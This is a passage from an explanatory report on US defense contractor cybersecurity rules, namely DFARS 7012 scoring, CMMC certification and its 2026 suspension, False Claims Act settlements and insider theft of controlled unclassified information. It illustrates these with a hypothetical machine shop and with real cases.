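Suppose Calder Forge meets every other requirement but has no multifactor authentication and encrypts its files with an unvalidated product. It loses 5 points for the first gap and 3 for the second, so it scores 102. That is close to the maximum of 110, even though the clerk's stolen password was enough to get into the network. Training staff to spot insider threats is worth 1 point.

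The 2020 rule set no passing score. Calder Forge could post a score of 102 or −102 and still be eligible for the contract, as long as the score was current. DoD calls a self-assessment "Basic" and places low confidence in it. Government assessors can do a "Medium" assessment, which reviews the documents, or a "High" assessment, which also tests whether the controls work.

### New numbers for some clauses

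The federal acquisition overhaul that began in 2025 has moved the rules without repealing the old text. DoD made this change through a class deviation, an instruction to contracting officers to use different wording from the published regulation. *DFARS 7012*, a guide from the compliance services company Summit 7, lists the new number for the old assessment clause.

| Subject | Published regulation | 2026 deviation |
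|---|---|---|
| Policy and procedures | Subpart 204.73 | Section 240.370 |
| Safeguarding and incident reports | 252.204-7012 | 252.204-7012 |
| Notice to bidders about scores | 252.204-7019 | Not among the prescribed clauses |
| Assessments | 252.204-7020 | 252.240-7997 |
| CMMC | 252.204-7021 | 252.204-7021 |

Contracts signed before the change can still contain the old numbers. The deviation also changes the 7012 clause to name Revision 2 of NIST SP 800-171. The published clause refers to whichever version is in effect when DoD invites bids, so DoD needed a separate deviation to hold contractors to Revision 2 when NIST issued Revision 3 in May 2024.

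### How well contractors complied

The best public evidence of compliance comes from small audits. In 2019, the DoD inspector general's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks and Systems* found deficiencies at all nine contractors it assessed, including missing multifactor authentication, weak passwords and unrepaired vulnerabilities. The deadline had passed more than a year earlier. The audit also found that DoD's contracting offices had no process for verifying that contractors' networks met the standard and did not always know which contractors held CUI.

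A 2022 audit by the same office found similar problems at ten universities and other research contractors. The auditors did not choose either group at random, so the "nine out of nine" result can't be used to estimate a national failure rate. Still, the findings make it hard to believe that most contractors had met the standard by the end of 2017.

The Defense Contract Management Agency's assessors have published a list of the requirements companies fail most often. Validated encryption is first and multifactor authentication is second. The ranking does not show how many companies passed, but it suggests that the two gaps in the Calder Forge example are typical.

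GAO's *Defense Cybersecurity* (2022) examined DoD's own CUI systems rather than contractors' networks. Across about 2,900 systems, implementation of the requirements tied to CMMC ranged from 70 to 79 percent, and it was over 90 percent for authorizing systems to operate. DoD was asking small suppliers to meet their requirements more fully than it had met its own, although the rules for each were somewhat different.

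Self-reported scores are weaker evidence, because a company can be badly wrong about its own network. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, posted a score of 104 in 2021. The next year, a consultant it had hired calculated the score as −142, but the company did not update its posted score until 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it. It paid $4.6 million, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

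In a 2022 survey of 300 contractors commissioned by CyberSheath, 87 percent had scores below 70. CyberSheath sells compliance services to companies that worry about their scores, so it gains from alarming results. The finding is compatible with the inspector general's audits, but it should not carry much weight on its own.

### ILC Dover and the False Claims Act

A company can violate the False Claims Act by recklessly disregarding the truth as well as by lying. The government can recover up to three times its loss, plus penalties. Private citizens may sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money. The Justice Department has applied the law to cybersecurity through an initiative it announced in 2021.

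ILC Dover and its sister company ILC Astrospace agreed in November 2026 to pay $13 million over work for the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. The government alleged that ILC had knowingly billed for noncompliant work from January 2018 to October 2024, but did not allege a breach.

The evidence that ILC knew it fell short came largely from its own consultants. Legal 500 reports that the consultants told ILC in November 2018 and again in September 2024 that it lacked dozens of required controls. The government calculated that these findings would have produced scores of −59 and 21. Each missing control lowers the score by at most 5 points, so ILC must have lacked at least 34 controls in 2018 and at least 18 in 2024. It had no valid score in either year because it had no adequate security plan.

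ILC Astrospace posted no assessment between November 2020 and October 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *Two New FCA Cybersecurity Settlements Highlight The Importance Of Mastering The Basics* (2026). The government said the two companies' assessment failures made them ineligible for some of the awards in question. If so, whoever made those awards skipped the one check that the 2020 rule relied on. The whistleblower, ILC's former director of cybersecurity, also alleged that ILC Dover had no system for identifying which contracts involved CUI.

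These remain allegations, because ILC settled without admitting liability. Its current owner, Ingersoll Rand, told Starks (2026), in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*, that it learned of the problem after buying ILC Dover in June 2024 and had brought the company into compliance by that October. That timetable suggests the requirements could be met, though a company with a large parent can buy help that a 20-person shop cannot.

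Half of the $13 million was restitution, so the settlement was double the government's claimed loss. The whistleblower receives $2.35 million. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026) counts the case as the 17th settlement under the initiative and the tenth involving the 7012 clause. Whistleblowers started 11 of the 17 cases.

The Justice Department also pursues small suppliers. Swiss Automation, an Illinois machining company much like Calder Forge, paid $421,234 over poorly protected drawings of parts it made for prime contractors (Justice Department's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234*). Companies that disclose their own violations can expect some credit. Aero Turbine, which repairs jet engines in California, and its private equity owner did so and settled for $1.75 million, and the government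 acknowledged their cooperation (Justice Department's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M*).

Ten settlements in five years is very few for such a large supply base, and the cases are slow. Mondaq's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Under The Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative* reports that a former Honeywell employee sued in 2022 over failings that the government said began in 2020, and that Honeywell settled in September 2026 for about $2 million. Drawings stored on that network would have been exposed for years before anyone paid a penalty.

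Enforcement depends heavily on employees who know the network and are willing to sue, so which companies get caught is partly luck. A firm with an unhappy security director is more likely to be caught than an equally negligent firm that never hired a security director. DoD has relied more on such employees since July 2026, when it suspended the move to third-party certification. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) notes that all 110 requirements still apply and that, for now, they are verified mainly through self-assessment, supplemented by a limited number of government-led assessments.

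## What did CMMC add, and why was third-party certification suspended?

CMMC set a passing score for the self-assessments that DoD already collected, and was supposed to have outside assessors check most companies that hold CUI. The passing score began appearing in contracts in November 2025. DoD suspended the outside assessments in July 2026, four months before they were due to become a general condition of winning contracts. DoD said certification cost small companies too much and that there were too few assessors.

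### From five levels to three

The inspector general's 2019 audit found contractors failing to meet requirements they had agreed to, so DoD could no longer rely on their own assurances that they complied. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020, Congress told DoD to develop a consistent framework for contractors' cybersecurity.

DoD published the first version of CMMC in January 2020. It had five levels, which required from 17 security practices at the bottom to 171 at the top. A company with CUI needed Level 3, which combined the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171 with 20 that DoD had added. Every level required an outside assessor, and a company had to meet every practice at its level to pass. Even a landscaping firm would have needed a certificate if its contract involved non-public government information.

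Companies objected to the program's complexity, the number of requirements and, above all, the price of the assessments. In November 2021 DoD announced a simpler program with three levels. DoD dropped the requirements it had added to the NIST list, let companies at the lowest level assess themselves, and allowed companies to fix some problems after an assessment.

DoD also said at first that only about half of the companies with CUI would need an outside assessment, because the other half held nothing especially risky. But according to PubKGroup's *All CUI-Handling DoD Contractors Will Need Assessments Under CMMC 2.0*, David McKeown, the department's deputy chief information officer, later said that "pretty much everybody" with CUI would need one.

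DoD needed two regulations to put the new design into effect. The program rule of October 2024 (32 CFR Part 170) created the levels and assessment procedures. The contract rule of September 2025 let contracting officers write the levels into contracts. It took effect on November 10, 2025, and the rollout began that day (Styles, 2025, *DoD Begins Phased Implementation Of CMMC Final Rule*).

The rollout was to take three years. Phase 1 relied mainly on self-assessments. Phase 2 would have generally required third-party certification for Level 2 from November 10, 2026, and Phase 3 would have added Level 3 a year later.

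DoD's own buyers were poorly prepared for this. They have to choose the right level for each contract, and the CMMC office wanted 70 percent of the relevant staff, about 113,000 people, to take an introductory course within a year. GAO found that 267 had finished it by September 2025.

### The current levels

The lowest level protects federal contract information, which is non-public information a company receives or produces under a government contract. A delivery schedule might qualify. The other levels protect CUI. The table combines GAO's description of the levels with the program rule's limits on late repairs.

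| | Level 1 | Level 2, self-assessed | Level 2, certified | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Federal contract information | CUI that is not defense-related | Defense-related CUI | Critical CUI |
| Requirements | 15 | 110 | 110 | 110, plus 24 against advanced attackers |
| Assessor | The company | The company | A C3PAO, a private firm authorized to certify | DoD's own assessors (DIBCAC), after a C3PAO certificate |
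| Assessment | Every year | Every 3 years | Every 3 years | Every 3 years |
| Affirmation by a senior official | Every year | Every year | Every year | Every year |
| Repairs allowed afterwards | None | Minor gaps, within 180 days | Minor gaps, within 180 days | Up to 4 of the extra 24, with exceptions, within 180 days |

At Level 2 a company must score at least 88 out of 110 and may leave only minor gaps open. The same rules apply to self-assessments, which previously had no passing score.

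### Calder Forge gets a certificate

Suppose Calder Forge decides in January 2026 to get certified before Phase 2 begins. Its blade drawing is defense-related CUI, so the company will need an assessment by a C3PAO. The dates are invented, but the steps follow the program rule.

The company first has to decide what the assessors will examine. This includes every computer that stores or handles the drawing, and the tools that protect those computers. Many companies move their CUI onto a small separate system to keep the assessment manageable. This is awkward for Calder Forge because machinists, inspectors and purchasing clerks all open drawings during the day.

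The contractor then hires and pays a CMMC third-party assessment organization (C3PAO). It cannot use the consultants who helped it prepare, because they would be assessing their own work.

In March a team of at least two certified assessors arrives to read documents, interview employees and test equipment. The 110 requirements break down into 320 smaller checks, and a company that fails one check fails the whole requirement. A written policy of closing departing employees' accounts is not enough, because the assessors may pick a machinist who left in December and ask to see when his account was closed.

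They find three gaps. The company has no multifactor authentication, its encryption works but isn't validated by the government, and it has never trained its staff to recognize insider threats. They deduct 5, 3 and 1 points for these, which leaves a score of 101.

Calder Forge still fails, because it must have multifactor authentication in place before it can pass. A company may postpone only requirements worth a single point, and a few of those are excluded. The one exception to the single-point limit is encryption that works but lacks validation.

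Calder Forge issues login keys to all its employees, and the assessors return in June. The company now scores 106 and receives a *conditional* Level 2 status. It can win a Level 2 contract with that status, but it has 180 days to close the two remaining gaps. The training takes an afternoon, but replacing the encryption takes until October because the company has to change its file-sharing software. The C3PAO then checks those two items and records a *final* status. If Calder Forge had missed the deadline, its conditional status would have expired.

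The certificate lasts three years from the conditional result, so the months spent on repairs count toward the three years. Every year a senior official at the company must affirm that it still complies.

Companies could still finish this process voluntarily after the July suspension. Brillient (2026), a technology contractor in Virginia, announced on November 23 that it had earned final Level 2 status with no open items.

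### Too few assessors

In the program rule, DoD estimated that 76,598 companies would eventually need a Level 2 certificate from a C3PAO. Another 1,487 would need Level 3, about 4,000 could assess themselves at Level 2, and roughly 139,000 would need only Level 1. *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* (Smith, 2026) rounds the Level 2 certificate figure to 80,000.

As of December 2025, there were 92 authorized C3PAOs. Another 14 had passed DoD's inspection and were waiting for authorization, and 14 more were waiting for inspection. The country had 633 certified assessors, 290 of them qualified to lead a team.

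The number of certified companies is harder to determine because the results go into DoD databases that outsiders cannot search. A customer who wants to know a supplier's status has to ask the supplier.

The assessor numbers alone show the problem, though. Assessing 76,598 companies every three years means about 25,500 assessments a year, or 88 for each of the 290 lead assessors. Each would have to complete one about every three working days, including the paperwork. Demand would not have reached this level in November 2026, because the requirement applied only as contracts came up for award or renewal, but the number of assessors would have had to grow several times over within a few years.

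GAO warned in March 2026 that DoD had not documented how it would cope if the private sector failed to supply enough assessors. Officials told GAO that such factors were outside the department's control and that they planned to rely on waivers. GAO replied that waivers would not fix the shortage and, if DoD used enough of them, would defeat the purpose of the program. DoD's waiver memo also excluded work that required cleared contractors, so a small subcontractor on such a job could be unable to get either an assessor or a waiver.

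DoD accepted GAO's recommendation to plan for these risks. Four months later it suspended the requirement.

### The suspension of July 13, 2026

Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer, gave two main reasons in DoD's announcement, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (Lopez, 2026): certification was driving small businesses away from defense work, and there were not enough assessors to do the assessments by November. Michael Duffey, the under secretary for acquisition, added that the pause would keep companies in the supply base when DoD needed them most.

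The shortage of assessors is a better argument for a slower rollout than for dropping outside assessments. DoD could have kept certification for the most sensitive contracts and postponed it for the rest. The suspension may also make the shortage worse, because people have less reason to train as assessors for a requirement that might never return.

Davies and Duffey each issued a memorandum on July 13. Davies's placed all pending and future milestones "in abeyance until further notice", according to National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements*. This covered Level 3 as well as the C3PAO assessments. Duffey's told contracting officers what to do about it:

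- Amend open invitations to bid as soon as possible to remove C3PAO and Level 3 requirements.
- Remove the same requirements from existing contracts before the next option period or at the next routine modification.
- Grant no CMMC waivers during the review.

A contractor still had to meet any certification term in its existing contract until the contracting officer removed it, according to *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* by Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Holland & Knight. They also read the July memos as leaving DoD some discretion to require a C3PAO assessment. The September 3 memo left much less room for that, because it directed contracting officers to remove third-party requirements while keeping the self-assessments.

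Contractors' duties under the 7012 clause did not change, and they still had to post their scores and file annual affirmations. DoD also pointed companies to a short list of priorities called "Brilliant at the Basics", which covers office networks and factory equipment. McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) describes the list as a practical interim benchmark.

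### The reform task force

DoD gave a task force 60 days to review the whole program. Its members came from the White House, the Small Business Administration, and DoD offices including acquisition, intelligence, legal and information. Davies would not name the members but promised to publish their report, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). Contractors and assessors could contribute by answering a public request for information.

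The request asked what drove costs, which controls protected CUI best, which gave too little benefit for the effort, and whether DoD could accept commercial security products instead. It drew more than 1,100 responses, totaling over 10,000 pages. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, Davies said that more than half of the respondents supported the pause and some level of reform. That is weak evidence of what contractors in general think, because the respondents chose to write in, and companies that resent a rule are more likely to do that than companies that have quietly complied with it.

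Davies's office reported that inconsistent marking of CUI was one of the main complaints. Respondents wanted DoD to enforce portion marking, in which the government labels only the sensitive parts of a document, and to publish standard guidance on common types of data.

By late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the program's long-running problems, Federal News Network reported. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company called SmartCert, told the House hearing on November 18 that the task force had concluded that clearer marking could do more than anything else to reduce the number of companies facing certification costs. His account is second-hand and he wants that outcome, but it fits what Davies's office had already said.

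The reasoning is sound. If a program office marks a whole package of documents as CUI, every supplier that receives the package needs Level 2. If it marks only the pages that qualify as CUI, a supplier that never sees those pages can stay at Level 1. DoD controls the marking and can narrow it without changing the security standard.

Marking would do little to help heat treaters and other suppliers that need the whole drawing. At the same hearing, Lattie and Dave Dimlich, president of the reseller SD3IT, proposed secure online workspaces where small suppliers could open such files without building their own protected networks. Allison Giddens of Win-Tech thought this would help but said that machinists still need printed drawings on the shop floor. She also asked for a way to put questions about marking directly to the government and get an answer by a deadline (MeriTalk).

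### The case against certification

Small companies argue that certification costs too much for firms their size. Lattie's firm received a quote of just under $200,000 to prepare for a Level 2 assessment, pay the assessor and fix any problems. Lattie wanted DoD to keep the standard as it was but apply it only to information that matters.

Companies would bear some of that cost even without certification, because their contracts have obliged them to meet the 110 requirements for years. Part of what they resent about certification is the cost of doing what they had already promised to do. But certification does add the assessor's fee and the work of assembling evidence, which fall hardest on firms with few staff. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of companies that sell to the government, supported the pause, arguing that the shortage of C3PAOs was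 pushing up the price of assessments.

Davies instead objects that an assessment shows a company's security on only one day, while attackers keep changing their methods. DoD wants to move toward continuous checking.

She is right about the limits of an inspection every three years, since a company could pass in June and let its defenses decay by December. Self-assessment has the same weakness, because Level 2 contractors also do it every three years. Until DoD has a continuous system, the suspension replaces periodic third-party assessments with periodic self-assessments.

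Davies also complained that CMMC did nothing to keep a production line running during an attack. This is nearly true. The program rule mentions factory control systems, but at Level 2 an assessor checks little more than whether the company has documented them. Requirements to protect production would be a worthwhile addition, but they would serve a different goal from keeping drawings secret and would add to the burden on small manufacturers.

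### The case against self-assessment

The strongest evidence for outside assessment comes from the inspector general's audits and the MORSECORP and ILC Dover settlements. These are selected cases, but they suggest that a company's own account of its security can be badly wrong for years.

The Cyber AB, the nonprofit that authorizes C3PAOs for DoD, told the task force that there is "absolutely no substitute" for third-party checking. It also supported cutting duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations of the requirements. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, who helped create CMMC and later served as DoD's acting chief information officer, argued against loosening the standard now.

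Outside assessors can also find problems that a company was not looking for. Fuentes and colleagues cite industry reports that C3PAOs had been finding export control violations that the companies did not know about. Many engineering drawings are subject to both cybersecurity and export control rules, so an assessor who asks who can open a drawing may discover that a foreign employee can.

Most of the survey evidence comes from companies with something to sell. Two August surveys, by Kiteworks and CyberSheath, found that contractors' confidence about CMMC was outpacing their ability to prove compliance (Kovacs, 2026, *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*). Redspin, itself a C3PAO, surveyed contractors that summer and found that 75 percent saw value in Level 2 certification beyond eligibility for contracts. Of those, 69 percent mentioned independent validation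 (MeriTalk, *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*). Any respondents that had already paid for a certificate had reason to say it was worth having.

C3PAOs also have a conflict of interest, because the company being assessed chooses and pays its assessor. An assessor known for giving failing results may lose business to a more lenient one. The Cyber AB's supervision and DoD's inspections of C3PAOs are meant to prevent leniency, but they don't remove the incentive for it.

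The two sides are closer than they sound. Redspin's *Reforming CMMC RFI* proposes to reserve outside assessment for the CUI that would do the most damage if stolen, and to require a stricter form of self-assessment for the rest. It would also accept some commercial certifications as evidence and give more weight to the controls that reduce risk most. Redspin earns money from assessments, so its support for requiring fewer of them is more credible. Its main proposal is close to what DoD announced in 2021, before the department decided that nearly all CUI holders needed a C3PAO assessment.

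### Does certification reduce breaches?

There is no good public evidence on whether certification prevents thefts, or how many. The case for it rests on inference from three plausible claims: self-assessments are often wrong, outside assessors catch some of the errors, and several of the controls they insist on would block common attacks.

In 2021 GAO recommended that DoD develop measures of CMMC's results, and GAO considers that recommendation implemented. Yet in July 2026, six years after the program began, DoD was still asking companies which controls work best in practice and whether self-assessments improve security.

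DoD could probably answer these questions with information it already has. Contractors report cyber incidents to DoD, and DoD knows each company's CMMC status, so it could compare breach rates at certified and uncertified companies of similar size.

Two biases would distort the comparison. Certified companies keep better logs and so discover more of their breaches, which would make certification look less effective than it is. The companies that sought certificates early were probably more careful to begin with, which would make it look more effective. A gradual rollout would have reduced the second bias, because the timing of contracts, more than how careful a company was, would have decided who needed a certificate first. The suspension ended that opportunity for now.

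### The position in December 2026

Phase 2 did not start on November 10. In early December, Phase 1 was still in force, third-party certification was still suspended, and DoD had set no date for resuming it.

The CMMC program rule and both contract clauses remain in place, according to BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension*. DoD could therefore restart Phase 2 by withdrawing its memos. A different design, such as one that let more CUI holders assess themselves, would probably need new rules, and the last redesign took four years to get from an announcement to a contract.

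In June 2026 the council that writes the government-wide purchasing rules updated a proposal that would apply requirements based on NIST SP 800-171 to CUI in all federal contracts. If that rule takes effect, which may happen before the CMMC pause ends, contractors could owe similar duties to civilian agencies.

Prime contractors can also choose to keep requiring certificates from their suppliers. In the Redspin survey, only 23 percent of primes said they were relaxing the Phase 2 requirements for suppliers, and 40 percent had not decided. About three-quarters of subcontractors said their primes had told them nothing about the pause. For a supplier like Calder Forge, the engine manufacturer's decision may matter more than DoD's.

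## Which thefts fall between the two sets of rules?

Employee theft of CUI gets the least attention from the two sets of rules. DoD divided the work mainly by kind of information rather than by kind of thief, so both sets of rules deal with employees and hackers. But the NISPOM also makes companies watch the people who handle classified information, while the cyber clauses require very little monitoring of the people who handle CUI.

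A 2016 Department of Defense rule made the division explicit. The department said it wanted a single reporting mechanism for cyber incidents on contractors' unclassified networks, and it left incidents on classified systems to the NISPOM.

### Four kinds of theft

| Theft | Rule | Monitoring | Who would learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider takes classified information | NISPOM insider threat program | User activity on classified systems, combined with personnel and security records | DCSA, and the FBI if it may be espionage |
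| Intruder takes classified information | NISPOM cyber incident reporting | Security controls that DCSA sets for classified systems | DCSA, immediately |
| Insider takes CUI | 7012 clause and NIST SP 800-171 | Audit logs | The DoD Cyber Crime Center (DC3), if the company notices and treats the copying as a cyber incident |
| Intruder takes CUI | 7012 clause and NIST SP 800-171 | Audit logs and monitoring of network traffic | DC3, within 72 hours of discovery |

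Whether the thief has a clearance also matters. A cleared contractor must report adverse information about its cleared employees, including any mishandling of protected information, even if the material is unclassified. Under the same regulation, eCFR's *Reporting requirements*, the contractor must also write to the FBI about possible espionage "at any of its locations", which can include activity on unclassified systems.

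If a cleared engineer at a cleared company sells CUI to a foreign government, both DCSA and the FBI should hear about it once the company finds out. If the engineer has no clearance, the company doesn't have to file an adverse information report on him, but it must still write to the FBI and send DCSA a copy. An uncleared machine shop has none of these duties.

### What NIST SP 800-171 requires for insiders

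DoD's contracting policy, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, requires "adequate security on all covered contractor information systems". That wording and most of the requirements that follow from it are about computers. The table compares Revision 2 of the NIST standard with what a cleared contractor must do.

| Subject | CUI under NIST SP 800-171 | Classified information under the NISPOM |
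|---|---|---|
| Person in charge | No insider threat official | A senior official |
| Training | How to recognize and report signs of an insider threat | The same subject, before access and then every year |
| Screening | A check that the company chooses | A government background investigation, then continuous vetting |
| Logs | Records that trace actions to individual users | Monitoring meant to detect insider threats |
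| Access limits | Only what the job requires | A clearance and a need to know |
| Other records | No duty to compare logs with personnel or legal records | Program staff combine them |
| Reports about a person | None to the government | Adverse information to DCSA, possible espionage to the FBI |
| Departures | Cut off access | Cut off access and tell DCSA |

The screening requirement is looser than its stated purpose suggests. Under the CMMC guidance reproduced in Truyo's *Screen Individuals*, screening is meant to judge a person's conduct, loyalty and reliability, but the company decides what the screening consists of. A company could reasonably choose a criminal record check for its machinists. It must screen people before giving them access, but the standard does not require it to screen them again.

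The training covers useful warning signs. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-171 v2* lists long-term job dissatisfaction, unexplained money and attempts to get information the job does not require. Employees should also learn how to report their concerns.

Access limits help least against the people who do the most sensitive work. The engineer who sold the blade drawing needed it for his job, so the log would have correctly recorded his access as authorized.

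### Revision 3 and CMMC Level 3

Revision 3 of NIST's *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) no longer has a separate requirement for insider threat training. NIST merged it into the general training requirement, according to CSF Tools' *Literacy Training and Awareness*.

A more important change to the access rules requires companies to disable the accounts of people who pose a significant risk. NIST explains these as people for whom there is reliable evidence that they intend harm or that an adversary will do harm through them. It adds that system administrators, human resources managers and lawyers need to coordinate closely when a company disables such accounts. This requirement is the closest the CUI standard comes to an insider threat program, but it applies only once somebody has the evidence, and the company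 has no duty to look for it. Revision 3 also requires companies to review employees' access privileges at regular intervals, which can vary by organization.

None of this binds defense contractors yet, because DoD still holds them to Revision 2, which the Code of Federal Regulations also specifies for CMMC.

CMMC Level 3 goes further in a few places. National Law Review lists a requirement to train staff on "suspicious behaviors" when they join, after a significant cyber event and at least once a year. Another requirement restricts system access to equipment the organization owns or issues, which would rule out a personal hard drive. Level 3 companies must also protect their systems if adverse information emerges about someone with access to CUI. But DoD expected under 2 percent of the companies with CUI to need Level 3, and the July 2026 suspension covers that level too.

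### Wei Sun's laptop

Wei Sun, an electrical engineer with a Secret clearance, worked for Raytheon's missile business in Tucson for ten years. Before a trip abroad in December 2018, he told the company he planned to take his work laptop. According to Quartz's *Raytheon engineer arrested for taking US missile defense secrets to China*, officials warned him that taking it would break federal law because it contained restricted data.

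He took the laptop anyway, connected to Raytheon's network from abroad and emailed his resignation. When he returned, he told security staff he had been only to Singapore and the Philippines. His story was inconsistent, and he eventually admitted taking the laptop to China. A company lawyer found export-controlled files on it, and the FBI arrested him the next day.

The files included data on an advanced missile guidance system. Prosecutors called the material unclassified (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, *Former Raytheon Engineer Sentenced for Exporting Sensitive Military-Related Technology to China*), although Quartz reported that court documents mentioned classified files. Sun pleaded guilty to violating the Arms Export Control Act and received 38 months in prison. The indictment did not allege that he had shared the files with anyone (Associated Press, *Former arms company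 engineer pleads guilty to weapons count*), but taking them to China without a license was enough to violate export law.

Raytheon's insider threat program covered Sun because he had a clearance, even though the data was unclassified. He also gave the company an unusually clear warning by telling it what he planned to do. Raytheon explained the law to him but let him leave with the laptop.

### Chenguang Gong's hard drives

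In January 2023, Chenguang Gong joined a California research company, which a company spokeswoman identified to The Washington Times (2024) as HRL Laboratories. He was hired to manage the design of circuits for infrared sensors, which the military uses to detect missile launches. Between March 30 and April 25, he copied more than 3,600 files to three personal storage devices.

The best account is an affidavit by an FBI agent, Neyman (2024), in *United States of America v. Chenguang Gong*. Many of the files in the case had markings such as "export controlled" and "for official use only", an older label for sensitive unclassified information. Neyman does not say whether Gong had a clearance.

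The chip designs were on a Unix system, so to copy them Gong had to run scripts to pack them into archives, transfer the archives to his Windows laptop and then copy them to a drive. His supervisor told the FBI that there was no legitimate business reason to do this. Gong could not open the designs at home without chip-design software that costs more than $100,000 to license.

HRL had two-factor login, an internal team monitoring its networks, and a rule against connecting personal devices to company laptops. Gong had signed a form acknowledging his security training. His laptop evidently still accepted personal drives, and he copied files on 16 days. As a manager, he also had access to the laboratory's full data repository, including manufacturing files unrelated to his job.

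The company discovered the copying after it began monitoring his network activity. On April 26 it searched his office, found a flash drive, interviewed him and fired him. The FBI never found the other two drives, which held about 1,700 of the files.

The company had little time to act. Gong accepted a job with a competitor by April 5 and finished copying company files to the two missing drives by April 10, but he didn't give notice until April 14. Many companies check what employees have downloaded once they resign. Here that check would have come four days too late. Blocking personal drives, or an alert on the first day of copying, could have stopped the files from leaving the company.

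A fuller insider threat program might have turned up other signs. For at least his first month at HRL, Gong still worked for his previous company, where he claimed to be on leave to care for his parents in China. He had also spent years applying to Chinese government programs that recruit scientists abroad, and in 2019 he made two subsidized trips to China for them while working for a defense company. HRL could have discovered the other job by calling his previous employer, but it had no obvious way to learn of the applications, which were in his own email.

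Gong pleaded guilty to theft of trade secrets and was sentenced in November 2025 to 46 months in prison. The court also imposed a $100,000 fine and $77,408 in restitution, according to *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California). HRL valued the secrets at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Trade secret law protects information only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, which is why Neyman describes HRL's door locks, login banners and training slides. If a supplier's security is careless, someone who steals its drawings could be harder to convict.

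Prosecutors used export law against Sun and trade secret law against Gong. They can use those laws to punish a thief whichever set of security rules the company was under, but only after somebody notices the theft.

### Intrusions into classified systems

Change 2 also required cleared defense contractors to immediately report cyber incidents on their classified systems, as Crowell & Moring's *Department of Defense Adds New Requirements* (2016) explains. The report must describe the attacker's method, summarize any DoD program information that may have been compromised, and include a sample of any malicious software the company has isolated. DoD can then ask to examine the company's equipment, but only to find out whether information created by or for DoD left the network and, if so, what it was.

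These duties add to the others, so a single attack on Calder Forge could require four reports. If the intruder reached both the engineering server and the classified workstations, Calder Forge would report the classified incident to DCSA immediately and the unclassified one to DC3 within 72 hours. It would also send DCSA another report if it confirmed the loss of classified information, and write to the FBI if the attack looked like espionage. Filing all of these would be burdensome, but the government would learn of the attack.

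This kind of intrusion is also harder to carry out. Calder Forge's six classified workstations have no connection to the rest of its network, so an outsider would probably need someone to carry something in. That happened to DoD in 2008, when an infected flash drive put malicious code on its classified network. Whoever plugged in the drive may not have known it was infected, but still counts as an insider threat under the official definition.

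### When the intruder gets hired

North Korea has placed technology workers in remote jobs at American companies under stolen or borrowed identities. Each worker asks the company to send a laptop to an address in the United States. An accomplice there connects it to a device that lets the worker control it from overseas, so the worker appears to the company to be logging in from an American home.

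In June 2025 the Justice Department announced charges in Massachusetts over a scheme that affected more than 100 American companies. One was a California defense contractor that develops equipment using artificial intelligence. Prosecutors said that between January and April 2024 an overseas conspirator used one of the contractor's laptops to open technical files, some marked as export-controlled.

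The intruder had a company laptop and a valid account. Multifactor authentication does little against this kind of intrusion, because the company issues the login to the impostor. The impostor may also pass a background check, since it examines the real American whose identity the worker has taken.

The accomplice can even be the person whose identity is used. Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, a US citizen from Maryland, used his own documents to get a job with a Virginia contractor, which checked his citizenship and put him on a Federal Aviation Administration project. A man in China did the work, on software that managed sensitive information about national defense. Vong was sentenced to 15 months in prison in December 2025.

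These schemes work best against unclassified work. A clearance investigation is much harder to fool, and people generally do classified work in person at approved sites. A company with remote staff and CUI has to detect the schemes from details held by different departments, such as a laptop delivered to an unexpected address or a new employee who does not look like the person in the interview.

### Should DoD join the two functions?

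The case for keeping the two sets of rules separate is strongest on law and privacy. People who apply for a clearance agree to let the government look into their debts, travel and foreign contacts in return for access to secrets, but a machinist who works from a CUI drawing has not agreed to this. Uncleared suppliers that reported on their employees would also be more exposed to defamation suits, because the NISPOM's protection covers required reports and these suppliers have no duty to report on their employees.

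The work also calls for different skills. Someone good at analyzing malicious software may be a poor judge of whether an engineer in debt needs help or is about to steal. Because thieves are rare, extending the NISPOM's reporting duties to every company with CUI would generate many reports about honest people.

Insider threat programs and contractor cybersecurity do, however, depend on much of the same technical data. ODNI matches the government's insider threat requirements to controls in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, from which NIST also drew the CUI standard. A company can therefore use one set of logs for both, and may have to, because an outsider with a stolen password and a dishonest employee can look identical in the logs at first. To tell them apart, the company needs to know whether the employee was at work, on leave or about to resign.

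The arguments for keeping the two sets of rules separate mostly concern government vetting and reports to the government, while those for joining them mostly concern what happens inside the company. DoD could therefore leave clearances as they are and require each company with CUI to name one person who sees both unusual copying and personnel changes. In 2016 the Defense Security Service told cleared contractors that it would consider a facility's size and complexity when assessing its insider threat program, and DoD could do the same here. In a 20-person company, the named person might be the owner.

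This would be a modest improvement. It would give a company a better chance of catching someone like Gong, who copied thousands of files, or an impostor with a suspicious delivery address, but it would probably not catch the engineer at Calder Forge, who needs to copy only one drawing.

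## How much did insiders and intruders each take?

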